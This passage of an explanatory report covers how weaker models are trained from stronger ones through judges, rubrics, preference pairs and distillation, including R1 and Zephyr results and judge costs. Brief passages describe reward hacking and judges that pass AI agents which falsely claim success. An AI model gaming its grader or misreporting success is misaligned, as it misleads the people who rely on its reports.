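This method (DPO) needs only a file of compared pairs, so a competitor can have a judge label them all first and then train without the judge. But the pairs normally come from the starting model, so they become less relevant as the learner changes. Motwani and colleagues instead had their judge compare every answer in a group with every other during training. Each answer's reward was the share of the others that it beat.

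### Rubric scores

A bare preference doesn't show what was wrong with the losing answer. A rubric splits quality into criteria that a judge can check separately. In the version by Gunjal and colleagues, the score of an answer is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, with 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

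Checking a mathematics answer against a known solution is like using a rubric with one criterion, whether the answer matches. Rubrics with more criteria therefore extend the training that worked for mathematics and code to medical advice, business reports and other work with no answer key. Rubrics can also help where a key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, notes that checking the final answer does not show how good the reasoning behind it was.

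The learner next needs to know which scores count as good, and 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, credits to the paper DeepSeekMath, compares each answer with the others in its group. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

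Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size.

Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The rubric has three items: the answer warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding (weight 1.0), tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist (0.7), and mentions paracetamol as the usual alternative (0.3). The weights add up to 2.0. The learner writes four answers.

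| Answer | Bleeding (1.0) | Doctor (0.7) | Paracetamol (0.3) | Score | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | +1.14 | More likely |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | 0.85 | +0.68 | More likely |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | 0.50 | −0.38 | Less likely |
| D | No | No | Yes | 0.15 | −1.44 | Much less likely |

The mean score is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.329, so A's advantage is (1.00 − 0.625) / 0.329, or 1.14. The update reinforces A and B. It makes C less likely, even though C met two of the three criteria, because C scored below the group's average. If the other three answers had all scored 0.15, C would have been the best of the four and the update would have reinforced it. As the learner improves, the average rises, and the update begins to penalize answers that it would have reinforced earlier.

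The same advantage applies to every token in an answer, so D's correct mention of paracetamol becomes less likely along with the rest of D. These errors average out only over many groups, in which good and bad sentences appear in different combinations. If all four answers get the same score, none has an advantage over the others, and the learner gains nothing from the prompt.

Because the scores are divided by their standard deviation, trivial differences between them, or a judge's random errors, can affect the update as much as large differences. If the four scores had been ten times closer together, the advantages would have been the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that the division also gives extra weight to questions that the learner nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Motwani and colleagues leave out the division and use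 only the score minus the mean.

### Scoring every word

On-policy distillation gives the learner a grade for each token. Despite the name, the learner doesn't copy finished answers. It writes its own, and the stronger model, called the teacher in this method, rates every token of them. In Thinking Machines Lab's version, the reward for a token is

log p(teacher) − log p(learner)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to that token after the same preceding text. If the learner gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the reward is −3.9. If the teacher gives it 60%, the reward is +0.18. Averaged over the learner's own writing, the reward is the negative of the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, which falls to zero when the models behave identically.

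Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. A small Qwen3 model did the arithmetic without accounting for melting. A much larger Qwen3 model scored its response, heavily penalizing the tokens where the reasoning first went wrong. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the earlier tokens. A rubric would have marked the final answer wrong without locating the mistake.

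Such detailed feedback saves a lot of computing. In one comparison by the Qwen team, training with it took about a tenth of the chip time of ordinary reinforcement learning. According to Fu, Huang and colleagues, the developers of Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 have reported using this method or a closely related one.

This method works only if the teacher's operator can run the learner's text through the teacher and get the probability it assigns to each token. The teacher computes these probabilities as it processes the text, and asking a chatbot to rate each word in conversation doesn't produce them. With an open-weight teacher, anyone can get them in a single pass over the text. Paid interfaces seldom provide them, and Interconnects says this means models behind an API can't be distilled in the original technical sense, which is training a learner to match the teacher's probabilities.

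A competitor can use the most informative kind of grading only if it has the teacher's weights. With this grading, it can train a smaller model to perform more like the best open-weight model, and a newly released model may become the teacher. Competitors normally get only text from a closed frontier model, in the form of answers to copy, preferences and rubric scores.

### From Constitutional AI to a judge in the loop

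AI feedback began as a way to save human labour. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to make Anthropic's assistant harmless without paying people to label harmful answers. They first had a model criticise and revise its own answers to harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on the revisions. The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model chose between them by answering a multiple-choice question that included one of 16 written principles, picked at random. One principle was to choose the answer that was less harmful and closer to what a wise, ethical and polite person would say.

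The label was the probability the feedback model gave each option. Pairs with nearly equal probabilities counted for less than clear cases, which worked much better than all-or-nothing labels. The feedback model was another of Anthropic's own language models rather than a stronger one from outside, and the aim was to improve conduct, not to transfer capability from one developer to another.

Bai and colleagues also used the feedback model only once. It labelled 182,831 pairs of answers, which they combined with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness to train a separate preference model, more often called a reward model, that takes an answer and returns a score. Training reduces −log σ(r_w − r_l), which pushes the winning answer's score, r_w, above the losing answer's score, r_l. The reward model then did all the grading during reinforcement learning, which used about 965,000 additional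 prompts and no new labels from the feedback model.

A reward model suits a competitor that can't rely on its access to the judge. It needs one batch of the judge's labels, runs on the competitor's own machines and keeps working if the judge's owner closes the account. But the reward model has learned only from the kinds of answers in that batch, so its scores become less trustworthy as the learner changes and starts writing different kinds of answers. This is one reason training penalizes the learner for drifting from the starting model, though the penalty also limits improvement. The competitor can collect fresh labels from time to time, but it needs access to the judge to do so.

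The stronger model can judge each answer as the weaker model produces it during training, so the competitor can change the judge's instructions partway through. Gunjal and colleagues used this method in 2025, with a separate rubric for each prompt instead of Anthropic's 16 general principles. A variant with one generic list for all prompts did worse, because general criteria miss requirements specific to each question.

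Motwani and colleagues went further in 2026 by changing the rubric during training. Every 100 steps, they added a criterion and gave it half the total weight, with the earlier criteria sharing the other half. They did this because, with a fixed rubric, the learner's scores kept rising after its stories had stopped improving. Their judge was a frozen copy of the learner, whereas a competitor that trains with a rented judge needs access to it for the whole run.

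### What the grading costs

Grading eight answers to each of 100,000 prompts takes 800,000 verdicts. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a judge read about 1,600 tokens per verdict. Judges that answered only yes or no wrote one token, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasoned first, wrote about 970. At those rates, grading all the answers would require reading about 1.28 billion tokens and writing up to about 780 million.

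The table applies the $0.28 per million tokens that DeepSeek charged for V4 Flash in July 2026 to both reading and writing. The last column assumes a more expensive closed model at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Those two prices are round numbers for illustration, not any company's quoted prices.

| How the judge works | Verdicts | V4 Flash | Dearer closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
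| One grade per answer, no reasoning | 0.8 million | $360 | $6,400 |
| One grade per answer, with reasoning | 0.8 million | $580 | $26,000 |
| Ten rubric items checked separately, with reasoning | 8 million | $5,800 | $260,000 |

Even the largest of these sums is tiny compared with the cost of building a leading system from scratch. Competitors can also use the cheaper methods. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge read the whole rubric at once and gave a single grade. Comparing all eight answers in pairs costs more because it takes 28 comparisons per prompt, or 2.8 million in all, and the judge has to read two answers each time.

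The number of requests may be a bigger obstacle than their cost. Even the cheapest row requires more than five times the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Long tasks can also make each judgment more expensive, because the judge may have to read an hour of an agent's work instead of one page of text.

### How accurate are current judges?

Wang and colleagues had specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting write rubrics for 80 professional tasks and mark three models' reports against them. Language models then did the same marking, one criterion at a time. The study scored these judges by macro-F1, which counts missed and mistaken verdicts separately for yes and for no, then averages the two results; a perfect judge gets 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 79.2. When other specialists re-marked a sample, the human markers agreed almost completely (a kappa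 of 0.912, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The scales differ, but the model judges were clearly less reliable than the specialists. Most of the better judges scored in the high 80s on physics but around 70 on chemistry.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b came within half a point of Gemini 2.5 Pro, at less than a fiftieth of the cost. On work like this, a competitor would lose almost nothing by grading with a model it can download. Both models date from 2025, however, and closed models have improved since.

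A good rubric partly makes up for a judge's weakness. Gunjal and colleagues showed judges of various sizes a doctor-approved answer and a deliberately damaged version of it. Every judge picked the approved answer more often with a rubric than without one, and the smallest judges improved the most.

Someone still has to write the rubric, and models are worse at that than at judging. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, asked models to judge whether programs were correct and then to write tests that would check this. The models judged well, with F1 scores from 0.74 to 0.90, but their tests accepted only 19–42% of the correct programs, mostly because the tests checked for requirements the task hadn't stated. The models wrote these tests in one attempt without reasoning first. When stronger models did reason first, the gap between judging and writing tests narrowed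 for a version of Claude Opus but not for GPT-5.1.

Gunjal and colleagues avoided part of this problem by showing the rubric-writing model a reference answer. Judges did better with those rubrics than with rubrics written without one. A competitor with limited access to a frontier model could therefore use its requests to get 100,000 rubrics, and have a cheap open-weight judge assign the 800,000 grades.

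Judges do worst on long tasks. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 recordings of AI agents operating computers and phones, and three people checked each one to see whether the agent had completed its task. The best of the 27 models tested as judges looked adequate on the full set. On the 284 hardest recordings, none reached 70% accuracy and the average was 52%, about the same as a coin toss. The people checking the recordings had also disagreed on many of these.

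The kind of mistakes a judge makes matters as much as the number. A judge that picks the better answer 70% of the time still improves the learner on average, provided its mistakes are random. The judges in Sun and colleagues' tests were all biased towards leniency, and were far more likely to pass a failed run in which the agent claimed success than to fail a good one. A learner trained on such verdicts can earn a high grade just by claiming success.

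Sun and colleagues considered a few judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, accurate enough to trust but too expensive for millions of verdicts. So they trained two judges, with 9 and 35 billion weights, partly to resist false claims of success. These came closest to the expensive judges' accuracy, at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost, and anyone can use them openly.

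## How much have judges and copied answers improved released models?

The largest gains have come from training released models on a stronger model's worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming. Training on a judge's grades has produced smaller gains, which are harder to interpret because in two of the best-documented experiments the same judge graded both the training answers and the final test.

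The experiments used different tests, so it helps to ask what share of the gap to the stronger model each one closed:

g = (after − before) / (stronger − before)

The value of g is 0 if the weaker model did not improve, 1 if it matched the stronger model, and negative if training made the weaker model worse. The same model can have a g near 1 on one test and near 0 on another.

### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

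In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, published the month the Google memo became public, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested the belief that copying would soon end closed models' lead. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an old model with 1.5 billion weights, and the two smallest LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion, on up to 150 million tokens of mostly ChatGPT conversations. They collected these without sending OpenAI any requests. About 50,000 came from a website where users shared them, and the rest came from a research dataset and two public chat servers.

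About 70 crowdworkers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated around 70% of the copies' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Alpaca's makers had found a similar result when they compared answers themselves.

But on tests with right and wrong answers, covering general knowledge, programming and factual questions, the copies did no better than the LLaMA models they started from, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, LLaMA 13B scored 20 before copying and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31, so g was −0.45. LLaMA 7B fell from 17 to 10.

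The copies had learned to write like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so 81% of the time, almost as often as a second answer from ChatGPT (83%). The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a copy explained the difference between two reinforcement learning methods in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a closing summary, but the content was entirely wrong.

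Crowdworkers without expert knowledge could easily miss such mistakes. Gudibande and colleagues also left programming out of the comparison because the workers couldn't reliably check it. GPT-4 showed the same trends when it compared the answers. This is more worrying for anyone who wants to train with a judge, because a judge that gives higher scores to a confident tone will reward the learner for adopting one.

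Copying worked much better on a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers resembling Natural Questions. Training on these raised LLaMA 13B's score from 20 to 27, a g of 0.64, and LLaMA 7B's from 17 to 22. Some of the gain may come from format, because ChatGPT's answers were only a few words long and the test accepts only exact matches. But the result does show that the earlier failure was partly due to the data, which contained few questions of this kind.

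Gudibande and colleagues advised open developers to build better base models, since moving from 7 to 13 billion weights helped more than adding conversations. They also pointed out that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily copy the other's style and behaviour. An open-weight release can give a competitor a comparable base model if the released model's pre-training is close to the frontier's. LLaMA's wasn't, so the experiment provides little evidence about stronger releases. The researchers also suggested that using ChatGPT to grade answers might work better, but they didn't test this.

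### What GPT-4's preferences added to Mistral 7B

Five months later, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used a stronger model for both copying and grading in *Zephyr*. They started from Mistral 7B, then the best open-weight base model of its size, and first fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5-turbo, selected from 1.47 million. Training on the full set had given the model bad habits, such as saying it had no personal experiences before explaining how to clean a car.

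For the second stage, they used a public dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four models. GPT-4 had rated all 256,000 answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. For each prompt, they paired the highest-rated answer with one of the other three, chosen at random, and trained on the pairs with DPO. None of the answers came from Mistral 7B, so the training was off-policy.

They also tried leaving out or replacing parts of the method:

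| Training given to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval (wins) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Copying only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Copying, then copying GPT-4's favourite answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| Copying, then one pass through the preferences | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Copying, then three passes (the final Zephyr) | 7.34 | 90.6% |
| *GPT-4, for comparison* | 8.99 | 95.3% |

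In MT-Bench, a model answers a question and a follow-up, and GPT-4 rates each reply from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judges whether a model's answer is better than one from text-davinci-003, whose answers Alpaca was trained to copy.

Training on preferences raised the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 7.34, a g of 0.30. This gain didn't come just from seeing better answers, since both scores fell when the model copied the answers GPT-4 preferred instead of comparing them with worse ones (third row). Preferences alone didn't work either, because a model that skipped the copying stage could answer a question but then kept printing the markers that separate speakers.

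Training on the preferences for three passes seems to have mattered for AlpacaEval, where a single pass added only 0.4 points, less than the margin of error. The model's test scores kept rising after the first pass, even though it could already pick the better answer in every training pair, which normally suggests that a model has begun to memorise.

Zephyr scored higher on MT-Bench than Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with a great deal of human feedback. Each of Zephyr's training runs took two to four hours on 16 A100 chips, which would cost less than $300 at the hourly price the Stanford group paid to train Alpaca.

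However, GPT-4 had rated the training answers and also marked both tests. Tunstall and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study, because GPT-4 is known to favour models trained on its output, as well as long answers that may be wrong. Even with GPT-4 marking, Zephyr remained much worse than the closed models in mathematics and programming. Zephyr also did better than other chat models of its size on four multiple-choice tests that GPT-4 didn't mark. But the study didn't compare it with its base model, Mistral 7B, so these results can't show whether the training added any knowledge or reasoning ability. The safest reading is that Zephyr became a much better chat assistant.

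### Copying DeepSeek-R1's reasoning

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, gives a weaker model far more to copy than ChatGPT's conversations did in 2023. Those conversations mostly showed finished answers, while R1 first writes out long reasoning, in which it checks its steps and goes back when something looks wrong.

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with its R1 model. DeepSeek did not then apply reinforcement learning, although it expected that to raise the scores further. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on four tests. AIME 2024 is a mathematics contest for high school students, and MATH-500 is a set of easier competition problems. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

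| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the model copied | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, copying R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B, copying R1 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 7B, copying R1 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, copying R1 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
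| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion model scored 7.2 points below R1 on AIME, or about two of the contest's 30 problems, and 9.4 points below it on GPQA. R1 is about 21 times larger, but it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, so the two models do a similar amount of calculation per token. The smaller models further down the table do less calculation, but their scores drop quickly.

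A small model rose from 14.6% to 45.8% on a popular mathematics test after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 of its best model's answers, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper attributes the figures to a study published in July 2026, but doesn't name the model or the test.

### Copying against reinforcement learning on the same model

The comparison in the sixth row of the table is more useful. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems, without any of R1's answers. Copying R1's answers produced a better model on every test. With the reinforcement learning result as "before" and the copying result as "after", g is 0.78 on AIME, 0.66 on LiveCodeBench, 0.47 on MATH-500 and 0.43 on GPQA.

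The difference on AIME was also too large to be explained by inconsistent answers. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved 60% of the problems when DeepSeek took the most common of its 64 answers to each. The model that had copied R1 solved 72.6% on average with a single answer. The copying model had apparently learned ways of solving problems that 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning had not taught the other model.

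A competitor can sometimes improve a model without copying somebody else's answers. DeepSeek made R1-Zero, R1's forerunner, by giving its own much larger base model problems with known answers and rewarding it for getting them right in the required format. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without using a stronger model. OpenAI reported 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1, the leading reasoning model at the time. Each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps used 512 answers, for a total of about 5.3 million, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long.

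The size of the base model seems to explain much of the difference. In DeepSeek's early trials, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of either a model with 7 billion weights or another with 16 billion. In a later experiment, a 7-billion-weight model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for a version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek chose the mathematics model because it came out before o1, so its pre-training data could not have included a reasoning model's output. Its 22.3% was still far below the 55.5% that a newer Qwen model of the same size reached after training on R1's answers.

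The size of the released model largely determines which method is worth paying for. If the model is small, copying answers is the much better choice. If it is very large, reinforcement learning with an answer key can improve it a lot, and a competitor may need neither a judge nor a teacher for mathematics and code.

DeepSeek avoided model judges for reasoning problems because it had found that, in long training runs, the model being trained learns to give answers that score well without being good (reward hacking). For general helpfulness, where no answer key exists, it trained a reward model on 66,000 comparisons made by V3. The resulting model, R1, outscores V3 on nearly every test, so the judge was weaker than the model it helped train. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

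### How broad the gains from R1 were

The smallest model in the table, with 1.5 billion weights, shows how uneven the improvement can be. It scored 28.9% on the AIME mathematics test, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. But it scored 33.8% on GPQA to GPT-4o's 49.9%, and solved about half as many programming problems. The mathematics scores alone would wrongly suggest that it is a better model than GPT-4o.

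DeepSeek tested R1 on twenty benchmarks, including factual recall, following instructions and fixing bugs in real software. It reported results for the copies on only five, all in mathematics, science or competitive programming, where long reasoning helps most. The results show that the copies improved at several kinds of reasoning, which is much more than Gudibande and colleagues found, but not whether they improved at anything else.

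The best Qwen copy was also some way behind the frontier. It trailed the December version of o1, released about a month before R1, by 6.6 points on AIME, 6.2 on LiveCodeBench and 13.6 on GPQA. A company with this model would have been close to o1 in mathematics but not in science.

Epoch AI estimates that copying R1 took about 4 billion tokens, or around 5,000 per example. At the prices used earlier for judges, a competitor would pay about $1,100 to have V4 Flash write that much, or $100,000 for the more expensive closed model. The competitor would also need the model's owner to let it see the reasoning. Anyone can see R1's reasoning, but Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic and OpenAI try to keep Chinese developers from accessing theirs.

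### Does the judge have to be stronger?

The rubric experiments by Gunjal and colleagues are especially informative about work that has no answer key because they varied one part of the method at a time. One series used about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, and tested the results on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

| How Qwen2.5-7B learned | HealthBench score |
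|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's grades, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's grades, by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Grades from a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Grades from a rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Grades from a rubric written by a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |

Models trained with OpenAI's small gpt-4o-mini as the judge scored 23.9% when the judge had no rubric and 35.9% when it had one. Much of this gain came from the reference answer, though. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed comparing answers with a reference, but the two scores are only 0.3 points apart.

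Copying did worst here, although it had won easily with R1. Differences in the data and the test may partly explain this. The medical answers came from experts and contained no long reasoning to imitate, and there were only a few thousand of them, compared with 800,000 from R1. HealthBench also rewards answers for covering many separate points, which is what training with a rubric teaches. This result doesn't show how well the learner would have done by copying a large number of answers from a frontier model.

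In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on their larger medical dataset with each of four judges, once with rubrics and once without, and kept everything else the same.

| Judge | With a rubric | Without a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

Replacing gpt-4o-mini with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge lowered the score by 3.3 points without a rubric and by 1.2 points with one. The 1.2-point drop is probably within the range of chance, since using the 7-billion judge also led to a score 1.7 points higher than using the 14-billion one. Elsewhere in the paper, two models trained on apparently the same prompts and rubrics differed by 1.3 points, scoring 35.9% and 37.2%.

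The 7-billion judge was an instruction-tuned version of the learner's own base model, so a competitor that had the rubrics could have got most of this improvement using only the family of models it had downloaded. But GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, so a stronger model still contributed something. To measure that contribution, Gunjal and colleagues had different models write HealthBench rubrics without seeing reference answers. Training on GPT-4o's rubrics gave a score of 34.2%, compared with 31.9% for rubrics from the 7-billion Qwen model. When OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the rubrics, giving it reference answers raised the score from 32.4% to 35.9%, which is more than the gap between the best and worst rubric writers.

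In these experiments, a stronger judge had a small advantage, and a good rubric made it smaller. But none of the judges was as far ahead of the learner as today's frontier models are ahead of a 7-billion-parameter model, and a judge that far ahead might detect things that make a bigger difference.

Like Zephyr, these models were tested by a judge that had also been used to train them. gpt-4o-mini, the judge for most of the training, also graded HealthBench, though it used the doctors' criteria there. GPQA provides an independent check because its questions are multiple-choice. Models trained with rubrics on science questions scored up to 7% higher on it than models trained on a judge's unaided grades. That is a relative gain, which would raise a score of 35% to about 37.5%. The 31% improvement the paper reports for HealthBench is also relative, and it also compares rubrics with unaided grades,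 not with the untrained model.

The paper reports that the rubric-trained models beat both the base model and Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. It doesn't report how the stronger models did on the same tests, so g is unknown. It covers only medicine and science.

A competitor can combine rubrics with answer keys. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a 2026 experiment that used answer keys for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either alone.

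### A narrow task in 2026

In *A Classifier That Teaches Itself*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) at FlowX.AI, a document-processing software company, brought a weaker model almost to the frontier on one task, sorting news items into four topics. Qwen3.5 9B, an open-weight model, got 80.6% of 1,000 items right, and Claude Opus 5 got 92.3%. After the team fine-tuned Qwen with LoRA on the task's own training examples, it got 91.1%, a g of 0.90.

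That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a conventional text classifier, a far simpler program that counts words and can't hold a conversation, scored 91.0% after training on the same examples. Qwen lacked practice with these four labels, and it didn't need a stronger model to get that practice.

Răduță and colleagues also ran a small test of a judge as teacher. They deliberately gave the conventional classifier too little training, so that it scored only 66.1%. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 label about 330 items that the classifier was unsure of, and retrained the classifier with these added. The score rose to 71.8%, and using GPT-5.4-mini as the judge gave the same result. As with Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics, the choice among the available judges made little difference.

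### Gain, cost and breadth compared

The next table compares the main results. For R1, "before" is the same Qwen model after reinforcement learning alone. For Gunjal and colleagues, it is the same learner trained on grades without a rubric.

| Experiment | Learner | Help from a stronger model | Test | Before | After | Stronger model | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gudibande and colleagues | LLaMA 13B | Varied ChatGPT conversations | Natural Questions | 20 | 15 | 31 | −0.45 |
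| Gudibande and colleagues | LLaMA 13B | 6,000 short factual answers | Natural Questions | 20 | 27 | 31 | 0.64 |
| Tunstall and colleagues | Mistral 7B, after copying | GPT-4's ratings of 256,000 answers | MT-Bench | 6.64 | 7.34 | 8.99 | 0.30 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Qwen2.5-32B | 800,000 examples from R1 | AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 0.78 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Qwen2.5-32B | 800,000 examples from R1 | GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 0.43 |
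| Gunjal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Rubrics and grades for 3,500 prompts | HealthBench | 23.9 | 35.9 | Not tested | Unknown |

The evidence for a rise in capability is strongest for copying R1's answers, because answer keys and program tests scored the results and the gains extended to three fields. It is weakest for Zephyr, whose gain is mainly in GPT-4's ratings. The evidence from the HealthBench gain is between the two, because a model did the scoring but doctors had written the criteria.

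None of these methods is expensive by the standards of frontier development. Training Zephyr, for example, took an afternoon on 16 chips. On-policy distillation can reduce training costs further, but normally only if the teacher's weights are open.

Epoch AI has tried to measure the benefit of copying by estimating how much more computing power a model would have needed in pre-training to reach the same score without it. For the R1 copies, the estimate was at least a hundred times as much on MATH but only several times as much on GPQA. Epoch AI considers such figures a poor guide to general capability because they depend so much on the choice of benchmark.

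Its evidence for a broader range of skills is limited. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included copied answers, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Other improvements contributed to that result, so copying accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI takes to be distilled from larger ones, are another example. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models often do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge. Distilled models may also be unusually well tuned to popular benchmarks, in which case their scores would overstate their broader abilities.

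From this, Epoch AI guesses that copying can reduce the computing power a developer needs across a broad set of skills by a factor of several, though probably not ten. If the factor were four, a competitor with a tenth of a frontier developer's computing power would perform as if it had two-fifths.

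## What can later training not add to a weaker model?

Training a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on R1's answers closed most of the gap to R1 that reinforcement learning alone had left in contest mathematics, but less than half of the gap in graduate-level science. More examples and longer training might have narrowed the remaining gaps, but some obstacles are harder to remove. A small model has little room for facts, and reinforcement learning may only make a model more reliable at things it could already do. Models also learn to exploit mistakes in how their answers are scored, and reinforcement learning needs computing power.

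### Why small models are worse at facts than at mathematics

A language model stores both facts and methods in its weights. Each fact has to be stored separately, because the capital of Tanzania can't be used to work out the capital of Burkina Faso. A method for solving equations needs to be stored only once to work on any number of problems. A model with fewer weights therefore has to leave out more facts, most likely those that appeared only a few times in its pre-training data.

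In mathematics, a small model can also make up for its size by writing out its steps. Each token requires another pass through the weights, so a small model that reasons at length can do more calculation than a large one that answers at once. The small model can also check a solution by substituting it into the equation. None of this helps it recall a name it never stored. When Alpaca gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, it could not have worked out the right answer by thinking for longer.

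Training on a judge's grades can't teach a model facts it lacks, and training on a stronger model's outputs teaches only the facts that appear in those examples. This would explain why the smallest model trained on R1's outputs beat GPT-4o at contest mathematics but lost to it on graduate science, and why OpenAI's "mini" models are often weaker on factual tests. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, though, because the models also differ in their training.

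A released model can be weaker than the frontier and still be large. Limited space for facts is a much smaller problem for a competitor that starts from a huge model such as Kimi K3 than for one that starts from a model with 7 billion weights.

A competitor can also train a model to look facts up. *KARL* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to make GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model, better at searching collections of documents. One version, trained on a single search task, came close to Claude Opus 4.5 on FreshStack, a different search task. But a model must also work out the answer from what it finds. On 87 questions where the original model and two trained versions had all found every document they needed, the original answered only 53% correctly. Two rounds of training raised that to 71%.

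### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Reinforcement learning with an answer key made R1-Zero far better at AIME problems, which looks like a new ability. But the base model may already have been able to solve most of those problems, only rarely. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

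pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliable the model is, and pass@k for a large k shows which problems it can solve at all.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. In this invented example, a test has just two problems:

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
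|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an answer key or a set of program tests supplies the reward. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

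A model with that many attempts might reach some answers by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K questions it had solved. It also assigned high probabilities to the solutions its trained version wrote, which suggests it could have written them itself.

A 7-billion-weight model trained to copy R1's answers still solved considerably more problems than its base model when both were given more attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that copying can give a model new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, could not.

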